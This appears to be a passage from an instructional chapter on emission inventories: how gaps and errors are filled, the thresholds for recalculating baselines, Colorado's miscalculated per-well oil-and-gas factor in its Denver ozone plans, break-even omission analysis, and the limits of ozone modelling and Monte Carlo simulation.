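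**Interpolation** fills a gap between two known years. In another of the chapter's examples, a statistical office stopped collecting data on waste incineration for three years. Emissions were 4,235 thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2003 and 4,655 in 2007. They rose by 420 over four years, or 105 a year, so the estimates for the missing years are 4,340, 4,445 and 4,550. Before interpolating, the compiler should check that nothing interrupted the incineration itself, such as a ban or a war.

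Linear interpolation is wrong for anything that grows by a constant percentage. An amount that grows this way from 100 to 400 in two years is at 200 after one year, but linear interpolation puts it at 250. Compilers can fit a curve instead, though a curve with too many terms may match the known points closely and be far off outside them.

**Extrapolation** extends a trend beyond the first or last known year. It's the weakest of the four because no known value on the far side constrains the estimate.

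| Technique | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Both methods in at least one year, preferably several | The ratio between the methods is changing |
| Surrogate data | A statistic closely linked to the emissions | Technology changes the link |
| Interpolation | Good estimates on both sides of the gap | Emissions jump around from year to year |
| Extrapolation | A steady trend | The trend is changing, or the period is long |

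Witi and colleagues recommend trying more than one technique before choosing, and recording the reason for the choice. If overlap gives 96 and fuel sales give 95, the compiler can be fairly comfortable with either estimate. If fuel sales give 80, one of the assumptions is wrong, and averaging the estimates wouldn't fix it. The compiler should also publish the previous and latest figures side by side, with the percentage difference for each year, so that readers can see how much of a change in the trend comes from the method.

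### How large an error has to be

Recalculating a long series takes work, and a compiler could spend years on trivial sources. Reporting systems therefore use some size thresholds to determine which small sources a compiler can leave unestimated, and others to determine when a correction is large enough to require recalculating the baseline.

Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, which governments adopted in 2018, a country may leave a category of greenhouse-gas emissions unestimated if its likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total, excluding land use and forestry, or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. All the categories omitted on these grounds must together stay below 0.1% of the same total. Developing countries that need flexibility may use 0.1% or 1 million tonnes for a single category, and 0.2% for all of them together.

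A country that emits 400 million tonnes a year can leave out a source of up to 200,000 tonnes, as long as everything it leaves out totals no more than 400,000 tonnes. For a country that emits more than a billion tonnes, the limit for a single source is capped at 500,000 tonnes. Recalculation has no such minimum, so a country that improves a method is supposed to apply the change to earlier years in the series, however small the effect.

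Companies have more freedom. Most of them use the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting rules from two non-profit organisations. Its *Corporate Standard* (2004) requires a company to recalculate its base-year emissions after a significant change, such as buying or selling a business, adopting a more accurate method or discovering an error, but not after ordinary growth. The standard doesn't prescribe a figure for "significant", so each company has to choose and disclose its own definition. Programmes that build on the standard have set thresholds. The former California Climate Action Registry used 10% of base-year emissions, and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has asked for 5% or less.

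The *Corporate Standard* does not accept a minimum size below which a company can ignore a source. It points out that someone has to estimate a source to know that it falls below the threshold, and by then most of the work is done. Such a threshold also biases the inventory, since every omission makes the total too low.

A fixed threshold for recalculation is easier to defend than case-by-case decisions. It avoids restating a decade of figures because of a trivial error. It also limits opportunism, because a company that decides each case separately may correct only the errors that improve its record.

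However, a threshold set as a percentage of the total can miss errors that matter. Suppose a company reports a baseline of 1,000,000 tonnes and current emissions of 960,000, a cut of 4%. It then discovers that the baseline was 40,000 tonnes too high. The error is below a 5% threshold, so the company can leave the baseline unchanged, even though correcting it would eliminate the entire reported cut. Small errors can also add up, which is why the Paris rules limit the sum of the omissions and why the California registry counted changes cumulatively. It seems sensible to use a fixed threshold to trigger routine recalculation and to keep a running total of the errors below it. Whether an error changes a particular conclusion is a separate question that depends on the conclusion's margin.

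### From per-unit factor to projection

Compilers usually project a category with the same formula they used for the inventory, per-unit factor × activity × (1 − reduction from controls), but with forecasts of the activity and the reduction. An error in the factor therefore changes the projection by the same proportion. The invented county's factor for drilling engines is half what it should be, so the county projects 10 tons instead of 20, and a better forecast of the number of wells wouldn't correct that error.

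The error also distorts decisions about controls. Suppose the county considers a rule that would halve emissions from drilling engines at a cost of $50,000 a day. Officials working from the low factor would expect it to remove 5 tons a day at $10,000 a ton, when it would actually remove 10 tons at $5,000 a ton. They may well reject the rule as too expensive, so an underestimated source tends to stay uncontrolled.

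If the factor is wrong by the same proportion every year, the error doesn't affect the category's own growth rate, but it does affect the total's, because the category has too little weight in the total. The county's recorded total falls by 25% over the five years, but with both of its errors corrected the fall is 19%.

A small error in the assumed effect of controls can cause a large error in projected emissions. If a rule is supposed to remove 80% of emissions but removes only 70%, then 30% remains instead of 20%, which is 50% more than assumed. If the county also used a factor that was half its true value, it would project 2 tons from drilling when the true figure is 6.

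The compiler can also count a control twice. A factor from recent measurements already reflects any controls the operators had at the time. If the compiler then applies the full expected reduction from those controls, the projection will be too low even though the factor is right.

### Colorado's wrong divisor

In 2022, Colorado was preparing two ozone plans for the Denver area. One was for EPA's 2008 limit of 75 parts per billion. The area had missed that limit so many times that EPA had classified the area as Severe, with a deadline of July 2027. The other was for the 2015 limit of 70 parts per billion, for which the area was classified as Moderate and had until 2024. In the August drafts, the state projected that the area would meet the 2008 limit by its deadline but not the 2015 limit.

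That autumn, outsiders compared the drafts with applications that drilling companies had filed with the state's oil and gas regulator. Matt Sura, a lawyer working with the environmental group Conservation Colorado, told CPR News about an application by PDC Energy. The company expected each new well to emit almost twice as much nitrogen oxide before production began as the state had assumed.

A group of cities and counties made a similar comparison in a filing, Local Government Coalition (2022). For 2023, the state had projected 7.6 tons a day from drilling rig engines and 9.5 from hydraulic fracturing engines, or 17.1 in all, which is about 6,200 tons a year. The state expected companies to start 1,874 wells, so the average was 3.3 tons per well. An application by another company, Kerr-McGee, for 209 wells implied an average of 6.5 tons per well.

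The coalition suggested that part of the gap might come from bookkeeping, since the company's figure included site-preparation machinery, which the state listed elsewhere. The state then found a simpler cause, an error in its own arithmetic. CPR News, citing the formal notice, explained that oil and gas companies had reported the total emissions from their drilling and fracturing. The state's calculation had divided that total by the number of wells drilled in 2017 instead of the number of wells that produced the emissions. Regulators wrote that this resulted in an "artificially low emissions factor".

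The factor came out too low and the estimate later almost doubled, so the divisor must have been nearly twice the right number. Most likely, the reported emissions came from only some of the operators, while the well count included every operator's wells. EPA notes that 11 producers supplied data for this part of the inventory. As a hypothetical example, 6,500 tons from 1,000 wells is 6.5 tons per well, but dividing by 1,970 wells gives 3.3. Westword's *Err Quality Commission?* described the right divisor as all operating wells, but that can't be correct because the region has tens of thousands of them, and dividing by that many would have made the factor far lower still.

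On 11 November 2022, the state's air regulators withdrew large parts of the plan for the 75 limit. CPR News reported that the nitrogen oxide estimate had gone from 17 to 33 tons, up 96%, but gave no period of time. The coalition's filing supplies it: the 17 is tons per day, projected for 2023. The 96% rise can then be carried through the rest of the inventory, leaving every other entry as it was:

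| Projection for 2023 | Draft plan | With the corrected factor |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling and fracturing engines, tons of nitrogen oxides a day | 17.1 | 33.5 |
| Average per well, tons | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| All oil and gas, tons a day | 57.6 | 74 |
| All human sources, tons a day | 148 | 164 |
| Oil and gas share | 39% | 45% |

The 45% matches the share that regulators announced after the correction, so the unit is almost certainly right. The corrected average per well also matches the figure in Kerr-McGee's application. In the draft, estimated nitrogen oxide emissions from drilling and fracturing were slightly lower than those from all the area's road traffic, which emitted about 19 tons a day. The corrected estimate is far higher than the traffic figure.

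The estimate for volatile organic compounds rose by only 11%, from about 7 tons to 8. Presumably most of that total came from entries that didn't use the faulty factor. Colorado took its figure for gas escaping from drilling mud, for example, from an EPA dataset.

### The industry's objection and the plan that went ahead

Dan Haley, then the head of the Colorado Oil and Gas Association, disputed the new numbers, telling CPR News that they appeared to count about 1,000 wells twice. If the extra wells were in the forecast of future drilling, taking 1,000 out of 1,874 would lower the corrected estimate from 33.5 tons a day to about 16, roughly where it had started. But if the double count was in the divisor, removing it would raise both the factor and the estimate. Answering the objection therefore required well records, which the state's reviewers went back to the following year.

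Haley also pointed to modelling in which traffic was the largest local contributor to ozone at several monitors, including one at Chatfield Reservoir that often has some of the highest readings. Both this result and the correction can be true, because the correction concerns tons emitted across nine counties and the modelling concerns ozone at individual monitors. Such modelling also starts from an inventory, so it is an independent check on the inventory only if the two don't share the same factor.

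The state went ahead with the plan for the 70 limit, arguing that the plan already projected a miss and higher emissions wouldn't change that. Caitlin Miller, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, objected in Westword that the same mistake had affected both plans. She was right that this plan's inventory was also wrong, but correcting it would still have left a projected miss. The state's governor-appointed air commission adopted the plan in December 2022, along with the parts of the other plan that the regulators hadn't withdrawn.

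Leaving the error in a plan that fails anyway still does harm, because other people use the plan's numbers. Colorado's inventories put oil and gas emissions at 78.2 tons of nitrogen oxides a day in 2017, and the draft plan projected 57.6 for 2023, a fall of 26%. If both years need about 16 more tons, the fall is 22%. If the 2017 figure was already right and only the projection was low, the fall is 5%. EPA's April 2024 proposal to approve the 2017 inventory didn't mention the divisor in its discussion of oil and gas, so readers can't tell from it which percentage is correct.

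### Rebuilding the inventory

From January to September 2023, the state worked on a replacement with the Regional Air Quality Council (the area's planning agency), a consulting firm called Ramboll and two outside experts. According to EPA's *Collaborative Expert Review of the Denver-Julesburg Basin Oil and Gas Emission Inventory* (2023), a set of conference slides, the group revised the 2017 inventory and the 2026 projection together. For drilling and fracturing, they multiplied average emissions per well, from a survey of operators, by the number of wells started, from the state oil and gas regulator's records. Basing both the emission factor and the activity count on wells also let the group catch wells that appeared twice.

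The projection still depended on several assumptions. The team expected slightly fewer new wells in 2026 than in 2017. It held emissions from existing engines and heaters at well sites constant and left out rules that had taken effect for those engines since 2017, which probably made the estimate too high. It also assumed that every new site would be as well controlled as the best-equipped sites of 2017, which could make the estimate too low. The operators in the survey already had some electric drilling rigs, so the average per well already included some of the benefit of electrification.

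With the new inventory, the model showed the area meeting the 75 limit after all. This doesn't establish that the error was harmless, because the team had also changed many other entries and revised the assumed ozone flowing in from outside the area. Comparing the old and new results can't separate these effects. Measuring the effect of the faulty factor alone would require running the old plan again with only that number changed.

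Another recalculation followed in November 2023, this time because EPA had updated its data and models. The Regional Air Quality Council lists new figures for vehicles in the 2011 baseline and for small, scattered sources in 2017 and 2026. The 2011 vehicle figures had to be revised because the state measures its required progress from that year. If the baseline had used the old vehicle model and later years the new one, part of the apparent progress would have come from the change in models.

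The Regional Air Quality Council's *Ozone (2008 8-Hour Standard)* records that the commission adopted the corrected plan on 15 December 2023. The correction had taken 13 months.

The per-well factor changed in the meantime. The Colorado Sun (2023) reported industry estimates of 8.3 tons of nitrogen oxides per well, up 30% from the year before. By February 2024, the state's oil and gas regulator, ECMC, was seeing the averages fall. Operators' plans for a particular year aren't directly comparable with an average for the whole area, but a projection to 2026 that uses one fixed number per well clearly omits changes in emissions per well.

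### What happened by 2026

The plan for the 70 ppb limit failed, as the state had expected. In June 2024, Colorado asked EPA to reclassify the area as Serious, and EPA agreed the next month. The new deadline is August 2027, according to the Regional Air Quality Council's *Ozone (2015 8-Hour Standard)*.

The forecast for the 75 limit soon looked doubtful too. In spring 2025, Mike Silverstein, the council's director, told The Colorado Sun that emission trends were flat and that new modelling put ozone closer to 80 parts per billion and didn't show the area reaching 75 in 2025 or 2026. Colorado asked EPA to reclassify the area again under the 70 limit, this time as Severe, which would move that deadline to 2032. The commission nevertheless approved a Serious-area plan in November 2025. According to the Regional Air Quality Council's *2026 Serious Area Ozone SIP (2015 70 ppb Ozone Standard) Documents*,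 even that version contained late corrections to the 2023 and 2026 inventories of small, scattered sources.

Federal decisions lagged behind these developments. EPA's final rule of 9 April 2026, *Air Plan Approval; Colorado; Serious Attainment Plan Contingency Measures and RACT Requirements* (2026), approved back-up measures and pollution-control requirements from the Serious plan for the 75 limit. That plan dates from 2020, before the work for two later classifications and one large correction. Colorado had withdrawn its attainment demonstration in July 2023 because the area had by then become Severe. An environmental group asked a court to intervene, and EPA (2025) reports that the court refused in January 2024.

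By early August 2026, the area had recorded 51 days with ozone above 70 parts per billion, 34 of them also above 75, compared with 23 days above 70 in all of 2025. Silverstein said in KUNC's *9 Colorado counties keep soaring above federal ozone limits, risking fresh sanctions* (2026) that modelling from a couple of years earlier had given the region a chance of meeting the limit by 2026, "but the data isn't bearing that out".

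The ozone readings can't show that the inventory was at fault again. The number of bad ozone days more than doubled in a year, but emissions almost certainly did not. The weather had also changed. The summer brought record heat and stagnant air, whereas 2025 had been cooler, with winds that helped clear the air.

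## Testing whether the conclusion survives

Colorado's wrong per-well factor undermined its projection that the Denver area would meet the 75 ppb limit, but not its projection that the area would exceed the 70 ppb limit. Before rebuilding an inventory, an analyst who finds a gap can often work out which conclusions it affects and how large it would have to be to overturn them.

### How coverage changes each kind of conclusion

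Dividing a recorded amount by its coverage, c, gives the true amount:

true level = recorded level / c

The invented county recorded 60 tons at 75% coverage, so the true level is 60 / 0.75 = 80 tons. An error in the coverage estimate matters more when coverage is low. If coverage is 75%, give or take ten percentage points, the true level is between 71 and 92 tons. If it's 20%, give or take ten points, the same 60 recorded tons could mean a true level anywhere from 200 to 600 tons.

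For growth, the analyst divides the true level in the new year by the true level in the old year:

true growth = recorded growth × (old c / new c)

Suppose a list of machines grows from 30 entries to 300 while its coverage falls from 30% of all machines to 15%. The true number of machines then rises from 100 to 2,000, so recorded growth is tenfold but true growth is twentyfold. If coverage had been the same both times, recorded growth would have been correct even though both counts were too low.

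The effect of coverage drift on an annual growth rate depends on how long the growth took. Over four years, tenfold growth is 78% a year and twentyfold growth is 111%. Over ten years, the rates are 26% and 35%. A long series therefore gives a more reliable growth rate than a short one if coverage has drifted by about the same amount in both.

Constant coverage is easy to confuse with a constant omission. The invented county's inventory omits 20 tons in both years, but its recorded total falls from 60 to 45, so its coverage falls from 75% to 69%. Correcting for this changes the recorded multiple of 0.75 to 0.75 × (0.75 / 0.692) ≈ 0.81, which is the 19% fall in the corrected inventory. An omission that stays the same size always makes the recorded percentage change larger than the true one.

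To compare two parts of an inventory, the analyst needs the coverage of each:

true ratio of A to B = recorded ratio × (c of B / c of A)

If a list puts 75% of computing capacity in country A and 25% in country B, the recorded ratio is 3 to 1. If the list covers 20% of A's capacity but only 10% of B's, the true ratio is 3 × (0.10 / 0.20) = 1.5, and A's share is 60%. A still has the majority, and would lose it only if the list covered more than three times as large a share of A's capacity as of B's.

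A conclusion that the total is below a limit holds as long as coverage is at least the recorded total divided by the limit. The county projected 45 tons against a limit of 50, so it needed 90% coverage and had 69%. A conclusion that the total is above a limit is much safer, because adding the omitted entries can only raise the total. It can fail only if some listed entries are wrong or counted twice.

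### The break-even omission

Often nobody knows the coverage well enough to use these formulas. The analyst can instead ask how much would have to be missing for the conclusion to fail. This amount is the **break-even omission**.

Suppose an inventory records a fall from 100 tons to 70, a cut of 30%. If it leaves out a source that emits a constant 20 tons, the true fall is from 120 to 90. The reduction is still 30 tons, but it's now only 25% of the baseline. For any constant omission u, the cut is

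30 / (100 + u)

If the law requires a cut of 27%, the plan passes as long as 100 + u is no more than 30 / 0.27 ≈ 111. The break-even omission is therefore about 11 tons. In general, with baseline B, projection P and required cut r, it is

u* = (B − P) / r − B

The result is sensitive to the recorded figures. The break-even omission would be under 4 tons if the projection were 72 tons instead of 70, and more than 18 tons if the projection were 68.

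This formula assumes that the missing source stays the same size, which may be wrong. If it emits u₀ tons in the base year and u₁ in the future year, the plan passes when 70 + u₁ is no more than 73% of 100 + u₀, or

u₁ ≤ 3 + 0.73 × u₀

| Missing in the base year, tons | Most that can be missing in the future year before the plan fails, tons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.7 |
| 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 17.6 |
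| 40 | 32.2 |

The plan fails if a new source that nobody projected emits just over 3 tons. But a 40-ton source that nobody ever listed doesn't change the conclusion if it shrinks to 32 tons, and a missing source of any size can't reverse the conclusion if it falls by 27% or more. Finding out whether a missing source is growing may therefore be more useful than measuring its size.

Equivalently, the plan passes if the inventory's coverage in the future year is at least 0.70 / 0.73, or about 96%, of its base-year level. The plan would pass with 20% coverage in both years, but would fail if coverage dropped from 95% to 90%.

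Statisticians use the term "breakdown point" for the largest departure from an assumption that leaves a conclusion standing. According to *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), the idea goes back to a 1959 analysis by Cornfield and colleagues, and Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition in 1995. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) has a compact version for the conclusion that an effect isn't negative:

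c_BP = sup{c ∈ [0,1] : [lower bound at c, upper bound at c] ⊆ [0, ∞)}

Here c is the size of the departure, not coverage. The range of possible values for the effect widens as c grows. The breakdown point is the largest c at which that whole range is at or above zero.

With two uncertain quantities, the breakdown point becomes a line, like the one the table traces for u₀ and u₁. The conclusion holds on one side of the line and fails on the other. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) uses such a line, called a breakdown frontier, for studies of policy effects that rest on two doubtful assumptions. The line is easiest to read when both quantities are in the same unit, as *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) points out about its own example. Both u₀ and u₁ are in tons, though for different years.

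### Comparing the break-even amount with the evidence

A break-even omission of 11 tons is hard to interpret without some idea of how much could be missing. Converting the amount into something people can count helps. At 0.25 tons per building site, 11 tons is the output of 44 sites. A county official who can't judge whether 11 tons of nitrogen oxides are missing probably knows whether the county has ten building sites or a hundred.

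The likely size of the omission has to come from an independent check. If permits and measurements suggest that 5 to 8 tons are missing, the true cut is between 27.8% and 28.6%, and the plan still passes. If they suggest 15 to 25 tons, the cut is between 24% and 26%, and the plan fails. If they can only narrow the amount to 5 to 20 tons, the range includes the break-even amount, and the evidence doesn't show whether the plan passes.

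Regulators have a similar problem when they can't put a value on some of a rule's benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends working out how large those benefits would have to be to justify the rule's costs. He suggests comparing that figure with an upper or lower bound on the benefits, or with the value already assigned in a similar case. If neither is available, the regulator should identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs.

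One of his examples is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The US Department of Transportation put the cost at $546–620 million and the benefits it could quantify at $265–396 million. For the rule to break even, the unquantified benefits, such as easier parking and sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. But the department also gave higher estimates of $924 million for the costs and $595 million for the benefits. When the recorded figures are uncertain, the break-even amount needs a range too. Depending on which estimates a reader combines here, it could be as high as $659 million, or the rule could pay for itself without any additional benefits.

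The analyst can use the same approach to report an undecided case. They can write that the plan achieves the required cut if the missing emissions are constant and below about 11 tons a day, that current evidence puts them between 5 and 20, and that a count of construction machinery would narrow the range. Writing that there is no evidence the omission changes the result would be true but misleading, because there is also no evidence that it doesn't.

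Somebody may have to act before better evidence arrives. The choice then depends on which mistake would be worse, and arithmetic can't settle that. In its modelling guidance, EPA (2018) expects less supporting material when a projection meets the limit by a wide margin and more rigorous analysis when it's close. EPA also asks states that leave out a source, for example because it is very small, to document why the omission is acceptable. A break-even calculation would be a good way to do that.

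### Relative modelling in air plans

An attainment demonstration has to predict a concentration, and air-quality models often get even the present concentration wrong. EPA therefore recommends using the model only for the change between the two years, and starting from what monitors have measured:

future pollution = measured base pollution × (modelled future pollution / modelled base pollution)

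The ratio of the model's future-year figure to its base-year figure is called the relative response factor. For ozone, the measured figure starts with the fourth-highest daily reading of each year, averaged over three years. EPA recommends averaging three such figures from overlapping periods. In its example, these are 76, 76 and 78 parts per billion (ppb), which average 76.7. If the model puts ozone at 90 ppb in the base year and 81 in the future year, the ratio is 0.9. The projection is then 76.7 × 0.9 ≈ 69 ppb, just under the current limit of 70, whereas the model's own figure of 81 would exceed it.

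The Coordinating Research Council (2019), a research body funded by the oil and car industries, explains that the method assumes real ozone changes by the same ratio as modelled ozone. EPA's main argument for this assumption is that whatever makes a model read too high or too low in the base year will probably affect the future year too. EPA's own analysis found that the size of the model's error had little influence on the ratio as long as the error was below about 20 ppb.

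Foley, Dolwick and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic evaluation of CMAQ part II*, tested the method on a change that had already happened. Between 2002 and 2005, a federal rule for power plants and the replacement of older vehicles cut nitrogen oxides substantially, and ozone fell by up to 20–30% in the eastern United States. The team projected 2005 ozone at more than 600 monitors and compared the results with measurements. The relative method accounted for 67% of the variation between monitors, compared with 37% for the model's direct output, so it was much better at predicting which places would have more ozone than others. But it barely reduced the average overestimate, from 4.1 ppb to 3.8 ppb.

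Foley and colleagues used emissions estimates compiled for 2005 itself and deliberately excluded errors in projecting emissions. Their result is good evidence that relative modelling reduces the effect of a model's faults, but not that the method works when the inventory is incomplete.

### Which inventory errors cancel

The measured starting point helps with omissions, because the air at a monitor already contains pollution from sources that nobody listed. The base-year level is therefore right even if the inventory isn't. But the ratio still comes from the inventory, so relative modelling, like any recorded growth rate, goes wrong when the inventory's coverage changes.

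The simplest case is a pollutant such as soot whose concentration is proportional to emissions. Suppose monitors measure 40 units, all of it local, and the recorded inventory falls from 100 tons to 70:

| What is wrong with the inventory | Corrected emissions, tons | Corrected ratio | Projected concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 to 70 | 0.70 | 28 |
| Every entry is half its true size in both years | 200 to 140 | 0.70 | 28 |
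| A constant 20 tons is missing from both years | 120 to 90 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 20 tons is missing from the base year only | 120 to 70 | 0.58 | 23 |
| 20 tons is missing from the future year only | 100 to 90 | 0.90 | 36 |

A uniform error cancels completely. An omission in the future year alone does the most damage here, because the base-year measurement does not reflect it. Controls that turn out weaker than planned have the same effect.

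The uncertainty in the ratio depends heavily on how much of the error cancels in practice. The Coordinating Research Council's *Uncertainty in Ozone Changes from Control Strategy Implementation* (2021) estimated this uncertainty for eastern Texas, using 2012 as the base year and 2020 as the future year. It was between 0.2% and 1.0% if errors in human-made emissions were the same in both years, and between 4.8% and 8.5% if they were independent. For the 69 ppb projection above, that would be less than 1 ppb in the first case and between 3 and 6 ppb in the second, so passing by 1 ppb is reassuring only if most of the error is shared.

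The truth lies between those extremes, and the council says better estimates of the correlation are needed. An analyst can at least ask where each error comes from. An error in a per-unit factor that the compiler uses for both years affects both estimates, while an optimistic forecast of what a new rule will achieve affects only the future year.

In Los Angeles, the direction of the effect depends on what happens to the missing emissions. Regulators there listed 639 tons a day of organic compounds for 2008 and projected 437 for 2030, a cut of 32%. *Projected ozone trends and changes in the ozone-precursor relationship* (2016) reports that, with the listed 2008 emissions, the model produced an average of 79% of the measured ozone at five of six monitoring sites. Raising those emissions by half brought the average to 100%. At the sixth site, in Los Angeles itself, the model's ozone had been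 about right with the original emissions and was 19% too high after the increase.

When the researchers added the missing emissions, about 320 tons a day, to the 2008 inventory but not the 2030 one, the cut in organic compounds became 54% and projected ozone fell by about 20%. The future looked better because the estimate of past emissions had risen. This result assumes that existing rules will eventually control the missing emissions. If those emissions shrank in step with the listed ones, the cut would be 32%, and if they stayed at 320 tons, it would be only 21%. The Coordinating Research Council and a trade association of truck and engine makers paid for the study. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but an assumption that affects the result this much deserves close scrutiny.

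A further difficulty is that ozone isn't proportional to emissions. In *Effects of Emission Adjustments on Peak Ground-Level Ozone Concentration in Southeast Texas*, Lin, Ho and colleagues modelled one day in August 2000 near Houston, where earlier work had shown that industry under-reported its organic compounds. Halving human-made organic compounds lowered the peak by 68 ppb, and halving nitrogen oxides lowered it by 42 ppb. Halving both lowered it by 54 ppb, less than halving the organic compounds alone. Where nitrogen oxides are plentiful compared with organic compounds, cutting them can raise ozone, so adding missing nitrogen oxides to an inventory doesn't necessarily raise the modelled ozone. An error in one pollutant can therefore change the predicted effect of controlling the other, and even a uniform error in both years may not cancel.

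Lin and colleagues got their model to within 2 ppb of the measured peak by scaling up industrial emissions of organic compounds until the results matched. Independent evidence supported an increase, but the close match can't confirm its size, since they chose the size to produce the match. EPA warns about this kind of tuning. If a model's weather data spread pollution out too much, modelled ozone will be too low, and raising emissions will correct it in the base year. The model will then contain two errors that offset each other in that year, and there's no reason to expect them to do so in the future.

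A real inventory error may also explain little of a model's disagreement with measurements. EPA (2021) identified several ways it had overestimated nitrogen oxide emissions from vehicles and other mobile sources. Its analysis up to then indicated that these errors had only a modest effect on the model's error in nitrogen oxide concentrations.

### Worst-case bounds

When several quantities are uncertain at once, an analyst can calculate the highest and lowest results they allow. Suppose a list shows tenfold growth, and the analyst knows only that coverage was between 10% and 50% in each year. The true growth could be as low as 10 × (0.10 / 0.50) = 2 or as high as 10 × (0.50 / 0.10) = 50.

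These bounds show that the total grew. Since this holds even in the worst case, there's no need to argue about which case is likely. But the bounds can't establish whether the total grew more than fifteenfold. The extremes also require coverage to have shifted from one end of its range to the other, which may be implausible if the same people compiled the list in the same way.

An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption. If coverage changed by no more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, true growth was between 6.7-fold and fifteenfold. This narrower range depends mostly on the assumption, which therefore needs its own evidence, such as a check of coverage in at least two different years. An estimate of a level may have no upper bound. If an inventory lists 60 tons and an unknown amount is missing, the analyst knows only that the total is at least 60 tons.

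### Scenarios

A scenario is a set of values that share one explanation. Suppose the same tenfold growth is recorded and coverage started at 30%. If coverage stayed at 30%, actual growth was also tenfold. If owners became more secretive and coverage fell to 15%, actual growth was twentyfold. If compilers found better sources and coverage rose to 45%, actual growth was about 6.7-fold.

Scenarios are more informative than a range of 6.7 to 20, because each one suggests something to check. If secrecy has increased, for example, there should be fewer announcements for the same amount of equipment sold. But the truth may not be among the scenarios that people thought of. Readers also tend to treat the middle scenario as the forecast, although nobody has given it a probability. In Los Angeles, the three scenarios for the missing emissions were cuts of 54%, 32% and 21%, and 32% isn't more likely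 just because it falls between the others.

### Random simulation and false confidence

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each entry from its range, adds up the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that stay within the limit is the estimated chance of meeting it. The method is useful because it accounts for how rarely separate errors all go in the same direction.

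The invented county shows how the simulation can mislead. If each of the three projected entries has a 95% range of ±10% and the errors are independent, the total of 45 tons has a 95% range of ±2.7 tons. The standard deviation is about 1.4 tons, so the limit of 50 tons is 3.6 standard deviations away. The simulation would give a chance of about 1 in 7,000 of exceeding the limit, although the true total for that year is 65 tons.

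As with the county's error bars, the range doesn't account for the missing machinery, however many runs there are. Adding a row for construction machinery, with any amount from 5 to 20 tons equally likely, lowers the chance of staying within the limit from over 99.9% to about 4%. This one row reverses the conclusion, and the new estimate still uses the wrong drilling factor.

Suppose the analyst isn't sure whether any machinery is missing and assigns a 50% chance that some is. The simulation then gives a 52% chance of meeting the limit. This figure does little more than restate the analyst's guess, and publishing it as the output of 10,000 runs would make it look better founded than it is.

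Assuming that the errors are independent can also make the range too narrow. If one faulty assumption shifted all three listed entries in the same direction, their combined error would be ±4.5 tons instead of ±2.7.

Bayesian Monte Carlo analysis, which EPA describes, is a partial remedy. It combines the simulated ranges with information on how well the model's results agree with observations. If measurements around the county indicated about 65 tons, every run near 45 would fit badly, and the analyst would have reason to suspect a missing source. But offsetting errors may also produce good agreement, so agreement doesn't prove that the list is complete.

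The Coordinating Research Council's Texas study took a simpler step that any simulation could copy and stated what it had left out. One omission was normal year-to-year variation in weather, which it put at 2–5 ppb, more than all the uncertainty it had calculated for the case of fully shared emission errors.

Bounds are usually the best place to start, since a conclusion that survives them needs no further work. If the bounds are too wide to settle the conclusion, scenarios can show which explanation matters most and what evidence would test it. Simulation is most useful once every important omission is listed with a defensible range.

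### A decision procedure

1. Write the conclusion as a number that could turn out to be wrong, such as "emissions fall by at least 27%". "Emissions fall substantially" can't be tested.
2. Estimate how much could be missing in each year, from evidence that the compilers didn't use. It's best to do this before calculating the break-even amount, because people who already know it may be tempted to choose a range that stays on the convenient side.
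3. Calculate the break-even omission. If the missing amount may have changed over time, calculate the line for both years.
4. Compare the two and report one of four outcomes.

The examples below all use the recorded fall from 100 tons to 70 and the required cut of 27%.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | The conclusion holds across the whole plausible range, and its figure hardly changes | The missing source also fell by 30%, so the cut is still 30% |
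| Weakened | The conclusion holds across the whole range, but with a smaller margin | A constant 5 to 8 tons is missing, so the cut is 27.8–28.6% |
| Reversed | The conclusion fails across the whole range | A constant 15 to 25 tons is missing, so the cut is 24–26% |
| Undetermined | The range includes the break-even amount, or nobody can estimate one of the two | A constant 5 to 20 tons is missing, so the cut is 25–28.6% |

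The outcome can differ between conclusions drawn from the same inventory. The invented county's true figures weaken the claim that emissions are falling and reverse the claim that the projected total stays under 50 tons.

Regulators knew that the projection in Colorado's withdrawn plan was missing about 16 tons of nitrogen oxides a day, but they did not know whether that was enough to push the modelled ozone over the limit and overturn the plan's conclusion.

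## Deciding whether a known error requires the work to be redone

Colorado withdrew its plan after finding the error, but agencies don't always do this. A plan can take years to prepare, and better data often arrive while EPA is still reviewing it. Officials may prefer to approve the plan as it stands. Opponents can then sue, so US judges have had to decide when better data require an agency to reconsider a conclusion.

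Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judges set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They mostly check whether the agency examined the relevant data and reasonably explained its choice, and they don't rerun the ozone model. They can therefore set aside an approval even if the plan's predictions about air quality are correct.

### Trucks in the San Joaquin Valley

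The San Joaquin Valley, eight counties in central California, missed a 1999 deadline for meeting the ozone limit of the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. California then missed two deadlines for submitting a new plan. In 2004 it asked EPA to classify the Valley as Extreme, which moved the deadline for meeting the limit to November 2010. It submitted a plan in November 2004.

The plan's vehicle emissions came from a state computer model, EMFAC2002, which counted heavy diesel trucks where their owners had registered them. A truck registered in Los Angeles but driven only in the Valley added nothing to the Valley's total. In November 2006 California released a new version, EMFAC2007, which counted trucks where people drove them. The state soon used it in a separate plan for a newer ozone limit. The estimate of the Valley's total nitrogen oxide emissions in 2008 was 429.1 tons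 a day in the first plan and 597.8 in the second, or 39% more.

If the new figure was right, the old inventory had 72% coverage. The old model's error was putting trucks in the wrong place, so its truck count and emissions per mile could both have been correct. That kind of error may barely change a statewide total but make the total for one valley far too low.

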